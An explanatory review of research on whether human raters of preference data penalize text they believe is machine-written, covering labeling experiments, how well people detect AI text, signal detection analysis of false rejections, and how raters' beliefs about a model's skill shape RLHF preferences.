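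In one experiment closely relevant to preference data, 3,590 people rated a story either for its artistry or for its objective quality and coherence. Labeling the story as AI-written lowered its ratings by about the same amount under both instructions. If the penalty came from artistic taste, asking about coherence should have reduced it. Telling raters to be objective may therefore do little by itself to reduce the bias, though a story's coherence is still more open to opinion than the answer to an arithmetic problem.

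The other experiment used five prize-winning stories by human writers. Its 1,572 readers marked these down too, by almost the same amount whether they thought an AI had written the story alone or had helped a person write it. Most experiments in the series had used ChatGPT's writing, which left unclear whether the label hurt only text that was mediocre or had some machine-like quality that the label confirmed. Disclosing help from AI had a similar effect in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024). Average quality ratings fell for both argumentative essays and stories, and readers often disagreed more about the same piece once they knew, so a label can add noise to ratings as well as bias.

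The 6.2 percent drop in scores can't be compared directly with the 33-point swing in choices because the two are on different scales. If readers' scores were spread about as widely as those in Todasco and Cesare's study, 6.2 percent would be roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, which is also the average aversion in the meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela. If raters applied that penalty when choosing between two equally good texts, and their scores for each text varied independently by one standard deviation, they would choose the text with the human label about 56 percent of the time. The gap between correct and swapped labels would then be around 11 points.

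That is close to the 13.7 points that Haverals and Martin found. A penalty of about 0.6 or 0.7 standard deviations, three times as large, would be needed to produce the gaps in Zhu and colleagues' three tasks. The comparison is rough because some of the spread in scores comes from differences in how strictly readers score. Those differences cancel when one reader compares two texts, so the true gap for a given penalty would be wider. Still, the creative-writing and literary-style experiments seem to show a similar, modest penalty, which makes Zhu and colleagues' results look unusually large.

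### Judging an argument and being persuaded by it

The best evidence against a penalty comes from research on political persuasion. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a persuasive message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A language model had written all the messages, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that the message came from "an expert AI model", told others that it came from "a policy expert", and gave the rest no information about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after reading.

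The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the human label moved it 1.04 points more than those with the AI label (95 percent confidence interval −0.80 to 2.89), so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with a difference of nearly 3 points, almost a third of the messages' whole effect. The AI label and no label differed by only 0.11 points. In the two labeled groups, 92 percent of participants believed the label, so inattention does not explain the result.

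*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that an AI label also made little difference to persuasion in conversation. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points among people who talked to an unlabeled chatbot and by 13.1 among those who saw the label. The results rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it afterwards, but people who didn't see it may well have realized they were talking to a bot.

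These results seem to contradict the 32-point gap in Zhu and colleagues' persuasion task, but Zhu's raters said which argument was stronger, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds. A reader can call an argument weak because a machine wrote it and still be persuaded by it. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar split. In one experiment, people who learned that advice came from an AI thought the source less competent, but they rated the advice as highly as before and were as willing to use it. In another, participants judged arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially when the human was an expert.

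The split between people's stated judgments and their reactions matters for preference data, which record only the judgments. If the judgments are more biased than the reactions, RLHF trains models on the more biased measure.

One of Gallegos and colleagues' measures does not fit this explanation. They also asked participants how accurate the message was, a stated judgment like the one a rater makes when checking a response, and the labels made no significant difference there either. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports the opposite, with few effects beyond accuracy. The wording of the label may explain the disagreement. An "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" sounds more reliable than an unspecified AI, and Gallegos and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to plainer labels. If the wording does explain it, raters who expect machines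 to make mistakes may drop that expectation when told that a particular machine is good.

### Ratings and behavior

Experiments that put money or effort at stake had results similar to those of the persuasion studies. Martin Abel, of Bowdoin College, gave 654 people the start of a short story, labeled as written by a human or by AI, and asked how much money or work they would give to read the rest. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story. It did not change how long they spent reading or how much they would give to continue, even among the 36 percent who said they valued human writing more. One of the experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* included a similar test, in which 864 readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece. The label had no detectable effect on how many did.

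Abel suggests that people may aspire to favor human authors more than they do. If so, giving raters a reason to judge accurately, such as pay that depends on accuracy, might bring their ratings closer to their behavior. Neither experiment tested this, since participants were free to rate the story however they liked.

But labels can change what experts do. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to edit abstracts for a mock conference and offered a reward if reviewers accepted the result. When the researchers did not know the source, they edited human-written abstracts more heavily than AI-generated ones. Knowing the source led them to edit the human-written abstracts less, and the difference largely disappeared. Knowing that an AI had written an abstract had only minor effects. In this case the bias looks more like deference to human authors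 than distrust of AI.

### Which readers show the penalty

Almost all of these participants were English speakers doing paid tasks online. Hazra and colleagues cite a German experiment by Fiedler and Döpke that also found the penalty among people who mark academic work. These evaluators favored thesis texts labeled as human-written, even when the label was false. Nakano and colleagues found the penalty among readers in Japan.

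Findings differ on who is most prone to this bias. Nakano and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use, and Todasco and Cesare's results depended on how people felt about AI. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, AI-labeled messages moved older participants about 3 points less than human-labeled ones, an exception to the general result. The 16 creative-writing experiments, which had far more participants than the others, showed no consistent differences by demographic group or familiarity with AI tools.

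These experiments make it hard to predict how biased the professional raters who supply preference data are. The raters know language models well, which some of this evidence suggests should make them more forgiving. But they also spend their days finding fault with what the models write, which participants in these experiments did for a few minutes at most.

The tasks leave a similar gap. The penalty is best established for judgments of stories, style, readability and summaries, where raters have some freedom in what counts as better. Raters did not judge whether an answer was correct in any of the three-condition comparisons. The closest case was one of Haverals and Martin's thirty styles, which has a rule about letters that a reader can check. The human label did not help the machine's passage in that style.

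## What raters do when no author is stated

Preference data rarely include the author labels used in these experiments, so a penalty for AI text can change a rater's choice only if the rater thinks one response is more likely than the other to be machine-written.

### Whether readers wonder who wrote a text

Most readers don't seem to think about AI authorship unless something prompts them. The two email experiments in which readers called senders "lazy" for using AI also included readers who were told nothing about authorship. In the first, *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) had 647 Americans read an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note to a friend or a job application. ChatGPT had written every email. One group was told that Alex had written the email word by word, another that a chatbot had generated all of it, and a third that it could be either. The fourth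 group judged Alex without being told anything about authorship.

Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into one standardized score. The score averaged 0.39 among people who thought Alex had written the email and −0.94 among those who thought a chatbot had. It averaged 0.43 among people told nothing about the author, so they treated a machine's email as they would have treated a person's. Inexperience with AI does not explain this, since 46 percent of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. According to The Conversation, the second experiment found that heavy users of AI were no more suspicious by default than people who never used it.

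Merely raising the possibility of AI did lower the score, to 0.13. Zhu and Molnar use this to estimate how strongly those readers suspected a machine. They assume that an unsure reader's impression is an average of the two sure impressions, weighted by the probability p that a machine wrote the email. Then

p = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

Even after the reminder, readers acted as if a person was about four times as likely as a machine to have written the email.

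Raters in preference work start from the other end, with a p that should be close to 1 for both responses. On the same averaging assumption, a penalty of a points for a text that is certainly machine-written moves the score difference between responses A and B by

a · (p_A − p_B)

The penalty in the news-summary experiment was 0.8 points. If a rater is 99 percent sure that a machine wrote the correct explanation of floating ice and 95 percent sure that a machine wrote the wrong one, a penalty of that size reduces the correct explanation's lead by only 0.03 points. If the rater is 70 percent sure about the correct explanation and 30 percent sure about the wrong one, the lead shrinks by 0.32 points, and the correct explanation wins 66 percent of the time instead of 73. The penalty therefore does more harm when raters are unsure whether people wrote some of the responses, as they might be in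 a project that mixes human-written answers with a model's.

### How well raters recognize machine-written text

Estimates of how well people can spot machine-written text range from chance to near-perfect accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell the work of six language models from that of human writers, even when the models were small. People who reported more expertise did better. Accuracy declined after about 30 texts in a row, which the researchers attributed to fatigue, and preference raters often judge far more than 30 responses.

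Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, got a very different result when they looked for the upper limit of human ability. Their 19 raters were students and researchers in language technology, all familiar with model output, and each worked in their native language. Across 16 datasets in nine languages, they identified the source correctly 87.6 percent of the time on average. They were almost always right about Russian news and answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, but did no better than chance on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and tweets in Arabic dialects.

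The raters usually saw a human text beside a machine text and had to pick the human one, which seems to be easier than judging one text alone. They noticed that human writers gave names, dates and figures where the machine text was general. The machine text also tended to use bullet points and uniform structures, and it missed cultural details. When the raters wrote new prompts that told the models to avoid these patterns, average accuracy fell to 72.5 percent.

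Raters may not need expertise in language technology to spot machine-written text if it is undisguised. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters checked survey answers for signs of AI and suspected 17.9 percent of them. The raters agreed fairly well, and their suspicions largely matched other signs that a respondent had used a language model. The researchers think the raters succeeded mainly because respondents had made little effort to hide their use of AI.

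However, a skilled rater should recognize both responses in a preference pair as machine-written and suspect them equally. Three raters averaged 97 percent accuracy when Wang and colleagues tested them on 600 pairs of Chinese student essays in which a machine could have written either essay, both or neither. The risk comes from raters who wrongly believe they can recognize machine-written text, and who take a bulleted list as proof that a machine wrote one response and a typing error as proof that a person wrote the other.

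Mistaken guesses about authorship also seem to depend on the content. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-generated disinformation, participants recognized machine-written text 58.6 percent of the time when it was fake but only 44.6 percent when it was truthful. If raters of chatbot answers did the same, they would suspect wrong answers more often, and the penalty would help correct answers more often than it caused false rejections. Fake news differs from a chatbot's wrong answer, though, and participants may have noticed its tone rather than its errors.

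### Preferring the text that looks human

Wang and colleagues also asked ten raters which text they preferred in six of the datasets: a person's, a machine's, a machine's written with the improved prompt, or none of them. Raters chose the person's text about half the time, and more often where they could recognize it. They generally preferred human writing among the Zhihu answers and student essays, where they could nearly always tell it from a machine's. Among Arabic tweets and Arabic and Russian summaries, where they often couldn't, they chose a machine's text at least two-thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters have a social or psychological bias toward writing by fellow humans, which appears when they can clearly identify it.

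The quality of the writing could produce the same pattern without any bias. A news article with no names, dates or figures is easy to recognize as machine-written, and it is also worse journalism. The raters found the machine-written essays wordy and shallow, with abrupt transitions, and those flaws would lower an essay's score even if the rater didn't suspect that a machine wrote it. Where the machine wrote as well as a person, raters would have more trouble recognizing its text and less reason to reject it.

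The Russian news articles are a slightly better test because several raters judged the same texts. One rater correctly identified whether a human or a machine wrote each article and preferred the human-written ones, while two less accurate raters preferred the machine-written ones. But an attentive reader may notice both that an article is vague and that a machine wrote it, and three raters are too few to show whether attention or bias explains the difference in preferences.

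One result also counts against a general preference for human writing. On 100 emotional questions from Zhihu, three of four raters preferred the machine's answers, even though raters had almost always recognized whether a person or a machine had answered questions from that site. Some of the human answers were mean-spirited, and the raters didn't favor those just because a person wrote them.

### Liking a text and believing that a person wrote it

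Differences in quality drop out if readers of the same text disagree about who wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* makes this comparison with data from Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, in which 230 people read ten poems without being told the authors. Five were by poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five were by ChatGPT 3.5 in the style of other poets. Readers rated each poem on fourteen qualities and then said whether a human or an AI had written it. The reanalysis describes each rating of how good a poem was, on a scale from 1 to 7, as a sum:

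rating = reader's usual level + poem's usual level + b · (1 if the reader judged it human, 0 if not)

The first two terms adjust for generous readers and for poems that everyone likes. Readers rated a poem b points higher when they judged it human, and the estimate of b was 0.89. In the same experiment, another 466 people read the poems with labels. Those who saw a poet's name gave ratings 0.81 points higher than those who saw "an AI program". The two figures are statistically indistinguishable, so at first sight a reader's private suspicion seems to lower a poem's rating as much as an explicit label does.

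Yet readers without labels rated the AI's poems higher than the poets', with averages of 5.30 and 4.18. They also judged the AI's poems to be human more often (61 percent, against 55 percent for the real poets). Suppose the whole 0.89 points were a penalty for suspected machine authorship. Because readers suspected the human poets' work slightly more often, the penalty would account for only 0.89 × (0.61 − 0.55), or about 0.05 points, of the AI's 1.12-point lead. A penalty can therefore change one reader's rating of one poem considerably but hardly affect the comparison between machine and human writing, as long as readers are bad at guessing which is which.

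But the 0.89 points may reflect readers deciding that a poem they liked must have been written by a person, rather than a penalty for seeming machine-written. Some readers suggested as much in a related experiment by Porter and Machery, where people could explain their guesses about authorship. They guessed "human" 90 percent of the time when their explanation mentioned merits such as beauty, emotion or soul, and 7 percent of the time when it used words like "generic" or "soulless". Only about one explanation in eight contained either kind of word, so this shows how some readers reason but not how common such reasoning is.

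A reader who senses a purpose behind a poem might also enjoy it more and find it more human. Or a reader who has praised a poem might call it human just to be consistent. The order of the questions doesn't show which explanation is right, because someone who rates a poem before being asked who wrote it may already have a suspicion. *Beauty Is Human* cites an earlier experiment on images in which the order was random and made no difference.

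Readers can suspect that a book is AI-written from the quality of the writing alone. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that about 4 percent accused a book of being AI-written. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so their reviewers must have been reacting to how the writing struck them. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did. Dibia suggests that "AI-generated" is becoming a general insult for formulaic prose. One target was a set of guides to a computing exam, which are formulaic because they have to follow the exam's published objectives.

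Experts make similar inferences. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 33 people trained in machine learning to guess whether a person, a language model or both had written the abstract of a research paper. The participants did no better than chance. One thought that a human-written abstract "feels like LLM generated" because it gave no results. Another credited a model's abstract to "a well educated researcher". Participants' guesses correlated with their ratings of clarity and engagement, but that correlation is not evidence of prejudice when a missing result makes an abstract both less useful and more likely to be taken for a model's.

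If raters first suspect that a response is machine-written and score it lower as a result, the recorded choice is wrong. If they suspect it because they already think it is bad, the choice is sound, and a developer who "corrected" the scores of suspected responses would discard real information about quality.

### Separating the two directions

An experiment can separate these explanations by keeping the text the same and changing either who readers believe wrote it or how much they enjoy it. Labels change the belief, and the labeled poems show that this alone can change ratings, but the ratings of readers who saw no label may have changed for a different reason. To test the other direction, an experiment could make readers enjoy a text more for reasons unrelated to it, then check whether they become more likely to think a person wrote it.

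*Beauty Is Human* suggests a method based on research into mood. People in a good mood say they are more satisfied with their lives, but the effect fades when someone points out where the mood came from. A researcher could play pleasant music to people as they read, then remind half of them that music can lift their mood. If readers treat enjoyment as evidence of a human author, the reminder should weaken the link between how much they like a text and whether they think a person wrote it. If belief drives enjoyment, the reminder should make little difference. The reminder might make people read more carefully, so a third group would need an equally distracting reminder about something irrelevant.

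Until someone runs such an experiment, the best clue comes from a survey in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and then named a favorite. The 9,152 people in the main analysis were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favorite, after allowing for the picture's general appearance and the person's general tendencies. The link was strongest, at 24.8 points, among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, which is what a penalty would produce. But it was still 16.6 points among those with the highest opinion, who presumably had less reason to penalize a machine. A penalty therefore probably explains part of the link, but not all of it. People may treat factual answers differently from pictures.

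The poetry and picture studies also asked people to think about authorship, and Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that this makes readers more critical. A rater asked only to pick the better response may suspect machine authorship less, or not at all.

### When raters prefer the text they suspect

In several recent comparisons without labels, raters chose the machine-written text even though they had some idea which one it was. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 researchers in language technology to compare passages from published papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had revised. The researchers found the revised passages clearer, by 0.38 standard deviations, and more exciting, by 0.26. They also slightly favored the revisions for authenticity and had no clear preference on trustworthiness. In interviews with five of them afterwards, most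 said they had guessed, without much confidence, which passage was the machine's. The group was generally negative about machine writing, but that opinion evidently didn't determine their ratings. However, the prompts had often asked GPT-3.5 to improve clarity, which gave it an advantage on that measure.

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) paired answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with a language model's answers to the same questions. They asked 100 raters which answer seemed more human and which they would rather like or endorse. The model's answer seemed more human in only 6.7 percent of comparisons, but raters preferred it in 60.4 percent. So in more than half of the comparisons, raters preferred the answer they thought less human.

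Zhang and colleagues also revised the model's answers to cut needless explanation. The revised answers seemed more human in 31.1 percent of comparisons and were preferred in 67.4 percent. That was a large gain in how human the answers seemed, so preference should also have risen a lot if raters were heavily penalizing text for seeming machine-written. It rose 7 points, which could be chance, and part of the rise may have come from the shorter explanations.

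These results don't rule out a penalty, since the model's answers might have won 70 percent of comparisons if nobody had suspected a machine wrote them. But the results suggest that a penalty based only on suspicion is usually too small to outweigh a clear advantage in quality. It could decide between two similar responses.

*HumT DumT* (2025) comes closer to real training data because it measured how human the tone was in hundreds of thousands of responses from existing preference datasets. Preferred responses were about 4 percent less human in tone than rejected ones, and they were less human in every topic. A penalty on machine-sounding text would produce the opposite. Greetings were an exception, perhaps because "Hi! How can I help you?" is more pleasant than "State your query." The researchers had expected people to prefer a less human tone because it is clearer and less deceptive. If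 they are right about the reason, raters who know that a model wrote both responses may mark down a response for sounding too much like a person.

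## Correct answers that raters reject

If distrust of machine-written text leads raters to mark correct answers wrong, training would steer the policy away from the truth. That would be worse than lowering a machine-written poem's score by half a point, which does little harm.

A high rate of false rejections does not prove that raters distrust machines, because unprejudiced raters also reject correct responses. They also make false acceptances, where they mark a wrong response as correct.

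### Confusion and strictness

Suppose three raters each check 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. An ordinary rater accepts 70 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones. A wary rater accepts 50 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. A lazy rater tosses a coin for each answer and accepts 50 of each kind. The wary and lazy raters both reject half of the correct answers, but of the two, only the wary rater can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

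Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these cases with two numbers:

d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ · [z(share of correct answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.7) is about 0.52. Discrimination, d′, is how well the rater tells correct answers from wrong ones. Strictness, c, is positive for a rater who leans towards rejecting. The ordinary rater has a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0. The wary rater has almost the same d′, 1.04, but a c of 0.52. The lazy rater has 0 for both.

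If raters distrust machines, c should be higher for answers they believe a machine wrote. If machine-written answers are merely harder to check, d′ should be lower. An experiment can tell these apart only if it shows raters both correct and wrong answers, each under a human label and a machine label.

### When rejecting a correct answer is reasonable

A rater can be stricter with machines without disliking them. Suppose a rater's check makes 30 percent of correct answers and 70 percent of wrong answers look doubtful. The rater thinks that people answer such questions correctly 80 percent of the time and that the model does so 50 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a doubtful-looking answer is correct is

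from a person: (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63 percent

from the model: (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 30 percent

A rater who accepts any answer that is more likely right than wrong will accept the person's doubtful answer and reject the model's. If the rater's beliefs are accurate, this is the best policy, and the rater will judge 70 of 100 model answers correctly, compared with 50 if they accepted every answer.

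Now suppose the model improves and is right 90 percent of the time. An answer that looks doubtful is now 79 percent likely to be correct, but a rater with the old belief still rejects it. Out of 100 answers, the rater wrongly rejects 27 of the 90 correct ones and catches 7 of the 10 wrong ones. The rater judges 70 answers correctly, but accepting all of them would have been right 90 times. The rater checks answers as well as before, and the extra mistakes come entirely from an outdated belief. Models improve quickly enough that many raters could have outdated beliefs about them.

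This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how good or bad each outcome is, as well as on how common each kind of case is. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the rater should accept only answers that are at least 80 percent likely to be correct. The improved model's doubtful answers, at 79 percent, would fall just below that threshold.

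A rater who accepts everything also gives the developer no information about which answers are better, even when 90 percent of those verdicts are right. A reward model could still learn this from the rater with the outdated belief, who accepts 70 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. False rejections, like other shared mistakes, do more lasting damage when raters repeatedly doubt the same kind of correct answer, such as a valid but unfamiliar proof.

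### Experiments that vary the label on right and wrong answers

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, come close to running the experiment that signal detection theory calls for. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Some participants read that a human had written the comments, others that an AI had, and others that one had written them with the other's help. A control group read nothing about the author.

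Participants rated the sound comments similarly under every label, averaging 3.84, so there was no sign of false rejection. The label mattered only for the fallacious comments, which averaged 2.53 with the AI label, 2.40 with no label and 3.35 with the human label. People were worse at telling good reasoning from bad with the human label, but about as critical with the AI label as with none. Those who thought a human had written the comments, with or without AI help, also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less carefully.

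Correct answers could still lose a comparison. On these averages, a sound comment would lead a fallacious one by about 1.3 points if the rater thought a machine wrote both, but by only about 0.5 if the rater thought a person wrote the fallacious one instead. However, Nahar and colleagues' participants rated one comment at a time, and they had just read an introduction to fallacies, which probably made them more alert than usual.

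*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy whether they were true or false, so participants seem to have applied a stricter threshold for judging a headline accurate. Labeling a headline false had three times as large an effect. Altay and Gilardi attribute the effect of the AI label to participants' assumption that AI had written the headlines with no human supervision.

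One likely reason for the difference is that a careful reader can find a fallacy in the comment itself but usually can't tell from a headline whether the event happened. Antoniou's model, described earlier, predicts that beliefs about the source matter more when an answer is hard to check. This also fits the results of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, in which participants (about 350 per label) rated advice labeled as AI-written 0.28 standard deviations less reliable than advice labeled as human-written. The label didn't affect how comprehensible they found the advice, which they could judge for themselves. But they also found the AI-labeled advice less empathic, so doubts about unverifiable facts can't be the whole explanation.

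*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* cites earlier experiments in which an AI label had no significant effect on credibility or quality, and suggests that differences between samples of volunteers may partly explain why the studies' results differ.

Results for experts are also mixed. In *Do as AI say*, physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with the help of written advice, some of it wrong. Human experts produced all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the AI-labeled advice as lower in quality, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate under either label. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes a similar experiment that used only correct advice. Physicians in that experiment rated the AI-labeled advice higher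 than the human-labeled advice, and their diagnoses were most accurate when the advice was labeled as AI and marks on the X-ray showed what it referred to.

One exercise in Haverals and Martin's study of literary style also has a checkable answer, because it forbids the letter "e". The translation of Queneau's passage never uses that letter, but GPT-4's passage uses it nine times. When the labels were correct, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's passage as the better match, compared with only 6 of 33 when the labels were swapped. The other 27 chose the passage that followed the rule even though it carried the AI label, so people didn't excuse the rule-breaking passage when they thought a human had written it.

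The sample is tiny, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from about −1 to 42 percentage points, so there may be no real difference. With thirty styles in the study, a few would probably go against the general trend by chance. The result is weak evidence that people can ignore a label when they can check the text against a rule. None of these experiments varied the label on computer code or mathematics, where checking is often possible but slow.

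### How often people reject correct machine answers

Larger studies measure how often people reject correct machine output, but don't compare it with human output. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80 percent of the time if it was wrong.

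Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they were reluctant to take advice of either kind. When they disagreed with the AI, it was right about 62 percent of the time and their final answers were right about 52 percent of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports similar reluctance among members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups rejected correct advice from an automated system about 45 percent of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. The study calls this "algorithm aversion", which implies that people rejected the advice because it came from an algorithm. But people also resist good advice from other people, and many of Berger and colleagues' participants had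 already committed to an answer of their own, which raters in preference work usually have not.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task much closer to a rater's job. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports and asked whether the greenhouse gas figure given "according to the AI" was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Some participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Among them, those with more negative attitudes rejected more of the correct figures, but they were more accurate overall because they accepted fewer wrong ones.

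That advantage depends on how often the machine is wrong. Beck and colleagues scored seven figures per person, four of them wrong. False rejections would have counted for more if most of the figures had been correct. If 90 percent had been correct, the wary rater described earlier would have given the right verdict about 54 percent of the time, and the ordinary rater 70 percent.

The AI's first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this did not meaningfully change how they judged the other seven. This is evidence against the idea that raters become harsher after seeing a model fail, at least when they can check each answer against a table.

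Participants rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, when each rejection meant the extra work of typing in a replacement. The design of a task can therefore change how strict raters are, regardless of what they think of AI.

The most striking false rejection in the experiment involved a correct figure for the company BlackBerry, which 79 percent of participants rejected. Recognizing that it was correct required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Participants most likely rejected the figure because they didn't understand this difference, and distrust probably had little to do with it.

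### Beliefs about what the model can do

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, directly tested whether raters' beliefs about a machine's abilities change their preferences, using a simulated self-driving car rather than text. Raters compared short clips of driving, and the researchers proposed that people judge a clip partly by how well they expect the car to drive afterwards. For example, overtaking a slow vehicle is a good move only if the car is skilled enough not to swerve.

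Their belief-based preference model gives each clip the score

score = Σ γ^t · A_belief(s_t, a_t)

where s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is what the car does. A_belief, the "advantage", is how much better that action is than what the rater expects the car to do on average in that situation, assuming that the car then goes on driving as the rater expects. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The chance that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

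P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = sigmoid(α · (score of clip 1 − score of clip 2))

where α measures how closely choices follow the scores. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the rater's beliefs built into the scores.

Dandekar and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage from a mistaken belief. The "return" is the discounted total reward that a policy can expect to collect. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, then

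return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

In the worst case, the mistake makes the policy choose an inferior action at every step. Each such choice loses at most δ, so the total discounted loss is at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the loss could be as much as ten times δ. It is smaller if the policy rarely reaches the situation that the rater misjudged. The proof assumes that raters are perfectly consistent and that the policy stores a separate choice for every situation, which language models do not do.

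To see the effect, the researchers simulated an agent crossing a seven-by-seven grid with a goal in one cell and cliffs in two others. A fixed share of the agent's moves was random. Simulated raters supplied the preferences, and their estimate of that share was sometimes wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

| Share of random moves the rater believed in | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
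|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the return was highest when raters' beliefs about the agent were accurate. The exception was the agent with 10 percent random moves, which did better when raters believed it was flawless. The flawless agent's return fell from 7.92 to 1.71 when raters believed that 30 percent of its moves were random. The worst agent's return fell by only about 1 point when raters believed it was flawless.

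The researchers then tested real people. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. Every clip showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Of the original 259 people, 46 remained in each group after attention checks and balancing.

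People who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, meaning that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to give the more cautious answers than the other person. Neither group differed reliably from the control group. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence, so less certain raters may react differently.

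Much of this does not apply to text. A clip stops partway through a drive, so a rater has good reason to wonder what the car will do next, but a written answer is finished when the rater reads it. With no later steps, γ is in effect 0 and the worst-case loss falls to δ. The theory fits better when raters judge part of an unfinished task, such as the first stages of a coding agent's work. The study also varied beliefs about a machine's skill, not beliefs about whether a machine or a person was driving.

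The same car drove in both clips, so the raters' distrust applied equally to each, yet it still changed their choices. The same could happen with text when a rater knows that two responses came from one model. Suppose one response makes five factual claims that the rater can't check and the other makes one. If the rater gives each claim an independent 95 percent chance of being true, they would give the longer response a 77 percent chance of being entirely correct and the shorter one a 95 percent chance. If the rater's trust falls to 80 percent per claim, those chances fall to 33 and 80 percent. A distrustful rater would therefore have more reason to pick the shorter response, even if every claim in the longer one is true. Dandekar and colleagues did not test this, but distrust could affect preference data in this way even when raters don't think the two responses had different authors.

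### Wrong answers that raters accept

Raters also accept many wrong answers, especially confident ones. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to respond either assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The researchers also checked a sample of the responses for comparison. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the response was assertive.

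Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers therefore probably marked some correct claims as errors because of the cautious tone, without any suspicion about who or what wrote them.

Hosking and colleagues also found that a bad general impression can affect judgments of fact. As an attention check, they sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt, but they still marked these responses as less factual. If suspecting a machine gives raters a similarly bad impression, they might also find factual errors that aren't there. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't vary authorship.

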